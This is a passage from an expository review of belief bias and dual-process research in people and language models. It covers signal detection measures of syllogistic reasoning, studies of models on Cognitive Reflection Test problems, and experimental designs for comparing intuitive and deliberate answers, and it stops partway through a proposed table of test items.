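
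Most later theories assumed that belief changes the quality of reasoning. According to one, people imagine a situation that fits the premises and look for counterexamples only if they don't believe the conclusion. Another predicts instead that people reason worse about unbelievable material, because it is harder to keep in mind.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A gap in percentages is a poor measure of how well people reason, because it also depends on how readily they say "valid". Psychologists can separate the two with signal detection theory, which they also use to study memory and perception.

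Suppose that every argument gives a person some impression of its strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The person says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Accepting a valid argument is a hit, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm. If the impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

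d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. This distance is the person's sensitivity, the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Moving the criterion does not change it.

A person with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a lenient criterion, half a standard deviation below the average invalid argument, would have 98 per cent hits and 69 per cent false alarms. With a neutral criterion, halfway between the averages for valid and invalid arguments, the same person would have 77 per cent hits and 23 per cent false alarms. The raw difference between hits and false alarms is 29 points in the first case and almost 55 in the second, although the person's ability is the same. The formula gives 1.5 both times, as 2.0 − 0.5 and as 0.75 − (−0.75).

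If people are more lenient with believable conclusions than with unbelievable ones, the raw difference between how often they accept valid and invalid arguments will be smaller for believable conclusions, even if belief has no effect on their reasoning. Evans and colleagues found that the difference was smaller for believable conclusions.

### Whether belief bias is only response bias

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is only this shift in the criterion. In one of their experiments, participants accepted 86 per cent of valid arguments and 61 per cent of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 68 and 32 per cent when they were unbelievable. The differences in acceptance are 25 and 36 points, but the corresponding values of d′, 0.80 and 0.94, are much closer.

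They also asked participants how confident they were, because confidence ratings show which arguments participants would have accepted under stricter or more lenient criteria. Counting only "very sure valid" as acceptance gives the results of a very strict criterion, and counting everything except "very sure invalid" gives those of a very lenient one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cut-off produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Two conditions whose points lie on the same curve have the same sensitivity. Dube and colleagues found that believable and unbelievable arguments shared one curve. The curve was also bent, as signal detection theory predicts, whereas the difference between the two rates is a fair measure of sensitivity only if the points lie on a straight line.

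Another common measure has a similar flaw. Many researchers compare accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, showed with simple algebra what this comparison measures. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, for believable (b) and unbelievable (u) conclusions, then

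accuracy gap = ½(H_b + F_b) − ½(H_u + F_u)

The right-hand side is just the difference in how often people say "valid" to believable and to unbelievable conclusions. For example, one experiment used abstract problems, which nobody could find believable or unbelievable. One group of participants expected 85 per cent of the arguments to be valid and another expected 15 per cent, although both saw the same problems, half of them valid. Treating the first group's answers as the "believable" ones gives accuracies of 74 and 44 per cent, which looks like a large belief bias.

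The original data fit the response-bias account less well. Applying the formula for d′ to the second and third experiments of Evans and colleagues gives about 0.7 and 0.9 for believable conclusions, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. The experiments were small, but a shift in the criterion does not explain differences of that size.

Klauer and Kellen replied to Dube and colleagues in 2011. They defended a model in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. The model predicts a straight line for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers, and they argued that it can also produce a curve when people rate their confidence. In their reanalysis, it fit the older data better than signal detection theory did. They concluded that belief bias is more than response bias.

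The largest analysis since then is *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, by Trippas, Kellen, Dube and colleagues (2018). It covers 22 studies with confidence ratings and 993 participants. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The evidence favoured practically no difference by a factor of about 7, which is reasonably strong but not overwhelming. They also found that the bell curves for valid and invalid arguments were about equally wide, so researchers can calculate d′ from yes-or-no answers without confidence ratings.

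People differed in ways that the average does not show. Trippas and colleagues had scores for 182 participants in one of the studies on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Participants who solved at least one problem on the test had a sensitivity of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Those who solved none had sensitivities of 0.55 and 0.49. Belief therefore does seem to affect the reasoning of more reflective people, who check an argument more carefully when they doubt its conclusion. The difficulty of the argument may matter too. *The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, reports an effect of belief on accuracy with complex syllogisms but not with simple ones.

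Pooling data from different people can also distort the sensitivity estimate itself. In an example from Trippas and colleagues, two people each have a sensitivity of 1, but one is strict (31 per cent hits, 7 per cent false alarms) and the other is neutral to lenient (84 and 50 per cent). Averaging their rates gives a sensitivity of only 0.76. A researcher who averaged over several language models or prompts would have the same problem.

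### A lenient criterion or a stronger-looking argument

Even a perfect measurement of sensitivity leaves two explanations open for why people accept believable conclusions more often. People may lower their criterion for believable conclusions, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them, whether valid or not. We can't tell which from their answers, because lowering the criterion by one unit has the same effect as moving the bell curves for valid and invalid arguments up by one unit.

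Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tested these explanations against each other by giving some participants only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believability changes how strong arguments seem, each group would adjust its criterion to the arguments it saw, and the bias would disappear. But the bias remained. Participants given believable conclusions accepted 82 per cent of valid and 58 per cent of invalid arguments, while those given unbelievable conclusions accepted 75 and 34 per cent. Stephens and colleagues therefore favour response bias as the explanation.

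Their argument depends on the groups adjusting their standards for judging validity. Both groups first practiced on the same kind of abstract problems. People who kept the standard they had used on those problems would show the bias even if believability changed only how strong the arguments seemed.

### Belief bias in language models

The syllogism experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, from the same study as the selection task, established the effect in earlier models. People and models reached moderate accuracy, and both did significantly better when the content supported the logic. In natural language inference, the easier task with the seas and puddles, content had little effect on the accuracy of either group. By the algebra above, an advantage on syllogisms with supportive content shows only that people and models called believable conclusions "valid" more often, not that they reasoned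 better about them.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that belief bias persists in most of a newer set of models. It also reports that the models were much better at judging logical form than at judging whether a conclusion was plausible, the reverse of what people tend to do.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) give more detailed figures in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premises, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. Half the conclusions are true and half are false. The researchers tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first asking for a direct answer and then letting the models write out their steps. The table shows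 the percentage of arguments that two of the models called valid, calculated from their accuracy figures. The last column shows the content effect the researchers report.

| Model and prompt | Valid, plausible | Invalid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct | 100.0 | 32.5 | 60.9 | 2.0 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with steps | 98.7 | 13.4 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.096 |
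| Qwen3 14B, direct | 97.3 | 9.2 | 60.9 | 2.9 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3 14B, with steps | 95.3 | 0.9 | 92.5 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

When they answered directly, both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments with false conclusions. A false premise, rather than the conclusion, may have caused these rejections, as in the example about umbrellas with petals.

Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average advantage that supportive content gives on valid and on invalid arguments. Written out, this is the same quantity as the accuracy gap in Rotello and Heit's formula, so it measures the difference in "valid" answers and says nothing about sensitivity. But because the paper gives accuracy for all four kinds of argument, a reader can work out sensitivity too. For direct answers, d′ is about 2.9 with plausible conclusions and 2.2 with implausible ones for Qwen2.5, and about 3.2 and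 2.1 for Qwen3. (These estimates add half a response to each count, a standard correction that keeps a score of 100 per cent from making d′ infinite.)

The criterion was clearly more lenient for plausible conclusions in both models, so much of their belief bias is response bias. The models also seem to have been worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was implausible, the opposite of what Evans and colleagues found in people. This second result is much less certain, because the difference for Qwen2.5 could be due to chance and nobody has checked whether the bell curves that fit human judgments also fit those of models.

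Writing out the steps reduced the content effect in both models, and Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that it almost eliminates the bias in Qwen2.5. However, a content effect measured in percentages shrinks whenever a model gets better at the task. Suppose the criteria for plausible and implausible conclusions are one standard deviation apart. The content effect is then 0.30 at a sensitivity of 1.5 and 0.06 at a sensitivity of 4, although the bias in the criterion is the same. For Qwen2.5, the distance between the two criteria seems to have fallen from about 1.9 to about 1 when it wrote out its steps, which is a proportionally smaller reduction than the fall in the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 suggests.

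### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments a model classified as valid, did the same for those it classified as invalid, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents "valid" as opposed to "invalid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using a separate task in which the model classified single statements as true or false.

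The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had almost nothing in common with directions from two control tasks, one about harmful requests and one about which of two categories includes the other. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in the later layers could also reverse a model's judgment of validity. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention on the model.

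It is still unclear what the shared direction represents. Calling something "true" and calling it "valid" are both ways of endorsing it, so the two directions might overlap because both contain a general tendency to endorse. In that case, the shared direction would represent a response bias. The control tasks make this less likely, but neither requires a model to endorse a statement.

The overlap can't fully explain the content effect either. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the overlap was greater. But the content effect was much smaller when the models wrote out their steps, even though the overlap stayed about the same. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

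They then tried to remove the bias by adding a direction that represents the difference between the two tasks. In Qwen2.5 the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility, so a low content effect does not show that a model reasons well.

### The SemEval-2026 competition

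A 2026 competition in SemEval, a long-running series on language processing, asked entrants to separate content from form. According to *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), systems had to judge whether syllogisms in several languages were valid, and the organisers scored both their accuracy and the size of their content effect. Scoring both is better than scoring either alone, because a system that relies on plausibility can still get many answers right, and a system that calls everything valid has no content effect.

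Several entrants reduced the effect by hiding the content. ITLC's system extracts the abstract structure of each argument before judging it. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses Qwen3 4B, which on its own showed limited ability and a high content effect, to translate each syllogism into logical formulas. A theorem prover then decides whether the conclusion follows. The prover uses only the logical form, so any remaining content effect must come from the translation. These are sensible ways to build a reliable system, but the system's score provides little evidence about how the language model itself reasons. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes training small models on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation, with the models still judging validity themselves. This also lowered the content effect.

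*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* warns that the main ranking score is so sensitive that, with a small sample, it can heavily penalise accurate, nearly unbiased systems. For example, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time on all four kinds of argument has a true content effect of zero. With 50 arguments of each kind, chance alone would often produce a measured effect of 0.03, and occasionally 0.06, so ranking good systems by differences of that size is partly random.

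### Measuring sensitivity in a model

The easiest improvement is to publish how often a model labels each of the four kinds of argument "valid". Anyone can then calculate sensitivity and the criterion separately, as with the Qwen models above. Trippas and colleagues recommend a regression that estimates both while accounting for differences between participants and between types of syllogism. For language models, prompts could take the place of participants.

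Where a model's probabilities are available, they can replace confidence ratings. For each argument, the researcher records

strength = log P("valid") − log P("invalid")

and tries every possible cut-off, which produces a complete ROC from a single pass through the test. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen valid argument gets a higher strength than a randomly chosen invalid one. It is 50 per cent for guessing and about 86 per cent for a sensitivity of 1.5. A general preference for the word "valid" adds the same amount to every argument's strength, so it cannot affect the area.

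Reasoning models need a different method because, once a model has written out its steps, its probability of answering "valid" is usually close to 0 or 1. Running each argument 20 or 30 times and counting the "valid" answers gives a usable measure of strength if the arguments are hard enough for the answers to vary. A researcher could also ask for a rating from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid", but this helps only if the model uses the middle of the scale.

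Another method is to show two arguments together, one valid and one invalid, and ask which is valid. A tendency to say "valid" doesn't help in choosing between them. Trippas, Verde and Handley used this method with people in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. Belief had no effect in their first two experiments, but it did in the next three, depending on participants' ability and thinking style. With a language model, both conclusions in a pair should be equally believable, and each pair should appear in both orders in case the model tends to choose whichever argument comes first. If a model did equally well on believable and unbelievable pairs but still accepted more believable arguments when shown them one at a time, its belief bias would be response bias.

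## Designs that separate intuitive from deliberate thinking

Dual-process theory holds that reasoning combines fast, effortless intuition with slow, effortful deliberation, which many psychologists call System 1 and System 2. The theory attributes many errors to intuition that deliberation didn't check. For example, someone who accepts a bad argument because its conclusion is believable may have reacted to the conclusion without checking the logic. Language models can similarly answer at once or write out steps first, but nobody has shown that their immediate answers are intuitions in the theory's sense. Experiments on people have also cast doubt on the idea that logical answers need deliberation.

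### Conflict and no-conflict items

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A person picks a tray, draws one marble and wins a prize if it is red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 per cent against 9, but people often pick the large one because it has more red marbles. This is a conflict item, a problem whose tempting answer differs from the correct one. With 11 red marbles in the large tray, the tempting answer would also be correct, and the problem would be a no-conflict item.

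The no-conflict item is the control. Someone who answers it correctly but gets the conflict item wrong has probably understood the question and given in to the tempting answer. Someone who gets both wrong may be guessing or may have misread the instructions.

In the standard version of the theory, intuition supplies the tempting answer first. Deliberation may then correct it, but deliberation takes effort, so many people stop at the first answer. This claim is about conflict items, where the correct answer is supposed to depend on deliberation. Under the theory, intuition can still be right, as when an adult says at once that 9 is more than 1, and deliberation can be wrong.

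If so, people who answer conflict items correctly should take longer and tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Hurrying or distracting people should also reduce the number of correct answers. De Neys reviews studies that support each prediction, although later studies have often found weaker effects or none.

### The bat-and-ball problem

All three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test are conflict items. In the bat-and-ball problem, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

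x + (x + 1) = 1.10

which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, or five cents. The tempting answer of 10 cents fails a simple check, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

In another of the problems, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, but it is tempting to say 100 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, although many people say day 24.

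Shane Frederick, who published the test, returned to the bat and ball nearly two decades later. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants. If people fail only because they don't stop to think, a warning or a hint should help a great deal. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) summarises what happened:

| What the experimenters did | Effect on correct answers |
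|---|---|
| Warned "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | Rose from 13% to 23% |
| Used various other warnings | Changed by between −9 and +17 points |
| Said that 10 cents is not the answer | Rose by 16 to 23 points |
| Asked people to consider the correct answer | More than doubled, to 31% |
| Gave the correct answer and asked people to enter it | 77% entered it |

Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they switch to the correct answer after learning that 10 cents is wrong, and "hopeless" if they still can't or won't find it. Some of the stubbornness may have other causes. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) says that a version that paid for correct answers would have been welcome, but that joking participants probably don't explain the results. *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023) suggests that some participants suspected a trick,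 since psychologists do sometimes deceive people. Suspicion could explain why people refused to enter an answer they had just read, but it is less likely to explain why a plain warning failed.

Another experiment by Meyer and Frederick shows that people can do the arithmetic. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes how the researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, while another group worked out the prices themselves and mostly got the same figures. The researchers then asked both groups whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group said they did, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that they did. People in the second group seem to have misjudged the difference to fit the wrong answer they had already reached.

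Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check their first answer only roughly. A bat at $1.00 and a ball at 10 cents differ by 90 cents, which is close enough to a dollar to pass. As the experimenters reduced the price difference in the problem, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14 to 57 per cent. Rough checking explains this well, because if the bat cost only 10 cents more than the ball, subtraction would give $1.00 for the ball and 10 cents for the bat, which is obviously wrong.

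These results weaken the test as a measure of deliberation. A wrong answer may come from someone who never checked or who checked badly. Even the tempting answer is not purely intuitive. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes that people often know how they reached it, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, whereas theorists usually describe intuition as unconscious.

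### Time pressure and memory load

Experimenters can also try to prevent deliberation. A short deadline leaves too little time for it, and a second task, such as remembering a pattern, uses up the working memory that deliberation needs. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people who had two seconds to judge an argument made more mistakes than people with unlimited time. In one of the largest studies, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in 2020, constraints of this kind lowered average accuracy from 62 to 52 per cent across a wide range of problems.

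So deliberation helps, but people still got most of the answers right when they had little chance to deliberate. These experiments also don't show that the tempting answer comes first. A person who answers correctly after ten seconds may have thought of the wrong answer and corrected it, or may have started calculating straight away. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs two answers from the same person to the same problem.

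### The two-response design

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and her colleagues introduced a design in which participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Participants rarely changed their answers. But nothing had forced them to respond quickly the first time, so their first answers might already have involved deliberation. Some later experiments set a deadline for the first answer, but the problems were so long that the deadline had to be 12 seconds.

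Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, shortened the problems. In one kind, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, one participant is "strong", and the question is whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The correct answer is an engineer, because there are 199 engineers for every boxer and "strong" would have to fit boxers more than 199 times as often as engineers to make a boxer more likely. The other problems were syllogisms in which validity and believability agreed or conflicted. Each problem had a conflict and a no-conflict version, shown to different participants.

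To set the deadline, the researchers asked 52 other people just to read the problems and click on an answer. This took 2.9 seconds on average for the problems about engineers and boxers and 2.6 for the syllogisms, so they allowed three seconds. They ran four experiments with about 100 people each. In one, they only asked for a quick first answer. The other three added the deadline, a pattern of four dots in a grid to remember, or both. The results were similar in all four, and the table gives averages for the conflict items.

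| First answer | Final answer | Engineers and boxers | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome was to give the tempting answer and keep it, as the standard theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that people who end up with the correct answer usually start with the wrong one, and most correct final answers had been correct from the start (74.8 per cent for the problems about engineers and boxers and 87.6 per cent for syllogisms).

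With only two options, some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Roughly how many can be estimated from the no-conflict items, where people's first answers were wrong about 8 per cent of the time for engineers and boxers and 23 per cent for syllogisms. If all those errors were unlucky guesses, the same percentage of first answers on the conflict items should be lucky guesses. People's first answers on the conflict items were correct 33 per cent of the time for engineers and boxers and 46 per cent for syllogisms. Guessing could therefore account for up to half of the correct first answers on syllogisms, but only about a quarter on the other problems. Participants were also confident in the answers they kept, and they tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next, which guessers would not.

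However, a quick correct answer doesn't have to involve much logic. The numbers appeared on the screen last, with the question, and participants could be right just by picking the larger group. The bat-and-ball problem has no such shortcut, and it has too many possible answers for guessing to matter much. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven further studies in which many people who solved the problem after deliberating had already solved it under time pressure and cognitive load. Bago and De Neys suggest that these people deliberate to verify an answer they already have.

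### Whether logic needs deliberation

De Neys concludes that theorists should drop the assumption he calls exclusivity, that intuition produces one kind of answer and deliberation another. Besides the two-response results, he cites evidence that people who give the tempting answer usually take longer over conflict items than over no-conflict ones and are less confident, even under time pressure or load. They seem to sense that something is wrong, though a few studies have failed to find these differences. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) designed a control version of the bat-and-ball problem without the tempting wrong answer. One way to do this is to say that the bat costs $1.00, leaving out "more than the ball", so that 10 cents is correct.

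He also makes a conceptual argument about what triggers deliberation, since people don't deliberate about everything. The trigger can't be a conflict between the deliberate answer and the intuitive one, as is commonly proposed, because there is no deliberate answer until deliberation has started. Adding a third system to compare the two answers doesn't help, because it would need the deliberate answer too. Running both systems all the time would avoid the problem, but it would use the effort that intuition is supposed to save. If intuition can produce both answers, the conflict between them could prompt a person to deliberate. Bago and De Neys sketch a model of this kind, in which the relative strength of competing intuitions determines the answer.

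Meyer and Frederick don't accept that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. Meyer points out that time limits and memory load markedly reduce correct answers, and that participants in the earlier research solved several modified versions of the problem. Many of the supposedly intuitive solutions came from later trials, when people might have been quickly applying a method they had just worked out. Byrd describes the remaining disagreement as one about how often and how people answer correctly without reflection. When he and his colleagues asked people to think aloud, the rate of correct but unreflective answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

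Neither side can easily settle the matter with a stricter deadline. De Neys reports that harder memory tasks and shorter deadlines usually leave the results unchanged. But he concedes that nobody can be sure participants didn't deliberate, because the theory has no time or load threshold that separates intuition from deliberation. A defender of exclusivity can therefore always say that a correct first answer involved brief deliberation.

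Meyer's objection about practice suggests that deliberation may also turn into intuition. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) briefly trained people in the logic of problems like the one about engineers and boxers. The training improved their answers and made their intuitions more logical. PsyPost's *The developing teenage brain* describes a study in which older adolescents gave more correct first answers than younger ones under time pressure and distraction. If an immediate answer depends on what a person has learned, it can't show which kinds of reasoning are intuitive by nature. This problem is far greater with language models, which learn from much more text than any person could read.

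### Early language models and the tempting answer

The best-known application of these ideas to models is the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which the ChatGPT models mostly avoided the tempting answers that earlier models had given. Of its 200 questions, 150 were new versions of the three Cognitive Reflection Test problems. The preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), includes a problem in which a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

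The researchers counted tempting answers separately from other errors. The table shows the results for the 150 problems.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
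| ChatGPT-4, told to give the shortest possible answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3-curie scored higher than the more capable davinci-003, but only by accident, because nearly all its correct answers were to problems like the one about machines, where repeating the most frequent number gives the right result. Davinci-003 interpreted the problems well enough to arrive at the tempting but wrong intuitive answer. When it had to write out the steps using algebra, it gave far fewer of these answers, but it wasn't good at algebra, so other mistakes replaced most of them.

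ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out steps when it was free to do so. Without them, nearly all its errors were the tempting answer. This is the study's best evidence for something like correction, although the effect is small. In this part of the study, ChatGPT-4 scored 95 per cent when free to write steps and 88 per cent without them, so it must have solved at least 83 per cent of the problems both ways. Of the problems it solved when free to write steps, it therefore also solved between 87 and 93 per cent without them. The roughly comparable figure for people solving syllogisms in the two-response design was 88 per cent. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but in both cases extra thinking seldom corrected a wrong answer.

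Davinci-003 could also learn to answer correctly straight away. With 30 solved examples in the prompt, its score on the potato problems rose from 0 to 78 per cent. On the machine problems, two examples raised it from 2 to 92 per cent. But every potato problem can be solved by halving the difference between the two amounts given, and the machine problems require only copying the right number, so the examples didn't necessarily teach the model to reason about prices or machines.

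To include questions without arithmetic, Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 questions containing a false assumption, modelled on "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" (it was Noah). Davinci-003 overlooked the false assumption 72 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT-4 spotted it 88 per cent of the time. The researchers sensibly counted a mistake as intuitive only after checking that the model could supply the relevant fact, since the mistake could otherwise have come from missing knowledge.

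The study had no matched no-conflict items, however, and ChatGPT-4's score might have fallen by a few points on any arithmetic problem it had to solve without writing anything down. The results show that models available by 2023 could avoid the classic traps, but not whether they did so by correcting an intuition, by having a better one, or by recognising the kind of problem.

### Reusing the test and the theory

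Later studies have mostly used the test or the theory without adding the controls that psychologists rely on. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure "dual-process reasoning" by accuracy on the Cognitive Reflection Test and by a questionnaire about thinking style. Neither measure separates intuitive from deliberate thinking, because a model can get full marks on the test by deliberating or by answering correctly immediately, and its description of its own thinking style is not evidence of how it solves problems.

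Accuracy scores also don't show which mistakes a model makes. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) tested models on a range of classic problems and found that most of their wrong answers were not the usual human ones. GPT-3.5 had the highest proportion of human-like errors, at only 21.7 per cent of its responses. A low score on a conflict item is therefore poor evidence that the model was biased towards the intuitive wrong answer.

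Other researchers treat reasoning and non-reasoning models as the two systems. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) does this to reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing size. Non-reasoning models did better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the hardest. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer, then shorter. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* compares this pattern with a 1966 experiment in which Kahneman and Beatty measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupils widened as people memorised more digits, but began to narrow beyond about six or seven. On this interpretation, models give up on hopeless tasks much as people do.

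The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, and so far the evidence for it is mainly that two curves have a similar shape. The paper points out that the models' effort peaked at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, but a puzzle of that size takes more than a hundred moves and has little in common with remembering seven digits. Some of the failures may not reflect the models' effort, since Lawsen attributed many of them to unsolvable puzzles and artificial token limits. Another group corrected some of the flaws, but the models still struggled with the harder puzzles.

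A more careful version compares each model with itself. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated online grocery store. In each of 3,600 runs, a model chose one product from each of six categories, with its reasoning either off or set to high. Some runs included a preselected product, which the researchers class as an automatic influence. Others used social influence, which they class as reflective because the shopper has to think about it. More reasoning made the models less susceptible to the preselected product and more susceptible to social influence.

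This result fits dual-process theory, but a simpler explanation also fits it. A model that writes more about a page may make more use of the information on it and, unlike a ticked box, other people's choices are information about the product. The reduced effect of preselection also occurred mainly in the providers' flagship models, and the increased effect of social influence mainly in their smaller ones, so few individual models may show both changes seen in the average.

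Halimeh and colleagues included a manipulation check, which tests whether an experimental change had its intended effect. They confirmed that the high setting improved performance on a standard deliberation task. The setting therefore changed something relevant, but an improvement on a hard task doesn't show that the answers without reasoning were intuitive. The researchers claim only a similarity in behaviour and say that the models need not have two systems.

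### Substitutes for time pressure

A deadline limits deliberation in people because deliberation takes time, and memorising a pattern of dots limits it because deliberation needs working memory. A time limit doesn't work the same way on a language model, which gives the same answer on a slow computer as on a fast one. Researchers therefore limit other things, but each of these limits changes more than the model's opportunity to deliberate.

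Limiting the number of tokens a model can write can prevent a chain of thought. In the selection-task study by Abe and colleagues, a ten-token limit left room for little more than the card numbers. But a model that begins with an explanation may reach the limit before it answers, so unfinished answers need their own category.

A model told to answer immediately can still write out its reasoning first. Hagendorff and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT-3.5 followed their instruction, and found that the share of its answers with written reasoning fell from 97 per cent to zero, while its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction also gave examples of short answers and told the model not to explain itself, so the prompt changed as well as the amount of writing. A reasoning model that hides its steps from the user might respond to such an instruction by shortening its visible answer without changing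 the hidden steps.

Lowering the reasoning setting controls those hidden steps more directly and keeps the prompt the same. For commercial models, it is probably the best available substitute. However, each company decides what its settings do, so "low" for one model may allow more reasoning than "high" for another. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model is worse because their training also differs.

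A distracting task is the hardest to transfer to models. Remembering four dots while solving a problem takes up a person's working memory, but a model can look the dots up in its prompt whenever it needs them. A drop in accuracy might only mean that irrelevant text or a second instruction had confused the model. Making the model switch between the two tasks as it writes would be more demanding, but it would also break up the chain of thought, which is a different kind of interference from filling working memory.

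None of these methods is known to isolate an intuition, because a language model has no separate fast process. It produces each token by passing the text through the same layers of its network once. The procedure is essentially the same for the answer to an easy question or a trick question and for each word of a long chain of thought. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves say that there is "nothing deliberate" in how the models generate the next word. A single pass can also involve several steps of calculation, since a large network has many layers.

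Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that human behaviour, like a language model's, comes from a single operation, completing patterns. They offer this as another explanation for the evidence behind dual-process theory. In their account, explicit rules guide behaviour while a person has them in mind, and experience gradually turns other rules into habits. Because the theory is itself modelled on language models, it isn't independent evidence that people resemble them.

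Training creates a second obstacle, because a model trained on millions of worked problems may immediately give an answer that an earlier model could reach only by writing out steps. An immediate correct answer may therefore result from a great deal of earlier deliberation by people or other models. Researchers have to measure again, for every model, which problems it can answer immediately and which it needs steps to solve. Users and developers also mostly decide how much a model reasons, as Halimeh and colleagues point out, whereas a person has to notice when to stop and think. An experiment in which the researcher turns reasoning on or off doesn't test this part of the theory, how a reasoner recognizes the need to deliberate.

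### Crossing conflict with reasoning budget

A better experiment would vary conflict together with reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may write before it has to answer. Removing the tempting wrong answer from a problem usually makes it easier in other ways too, so comparing conflict items with ordinary no-conflict items isn't enough. The following set therefore adds a third problem.

| Item | Problem | Correct | Tempting |
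|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A kettle and a mug cost $47 in total. The kettle costs $31 more than the mug. How much is the mug? | $8 | $16 |
| No conflict | A kettle and a mug cost $47 in total. The kettle costs $31. How much is the mug? | $16 | $16 |
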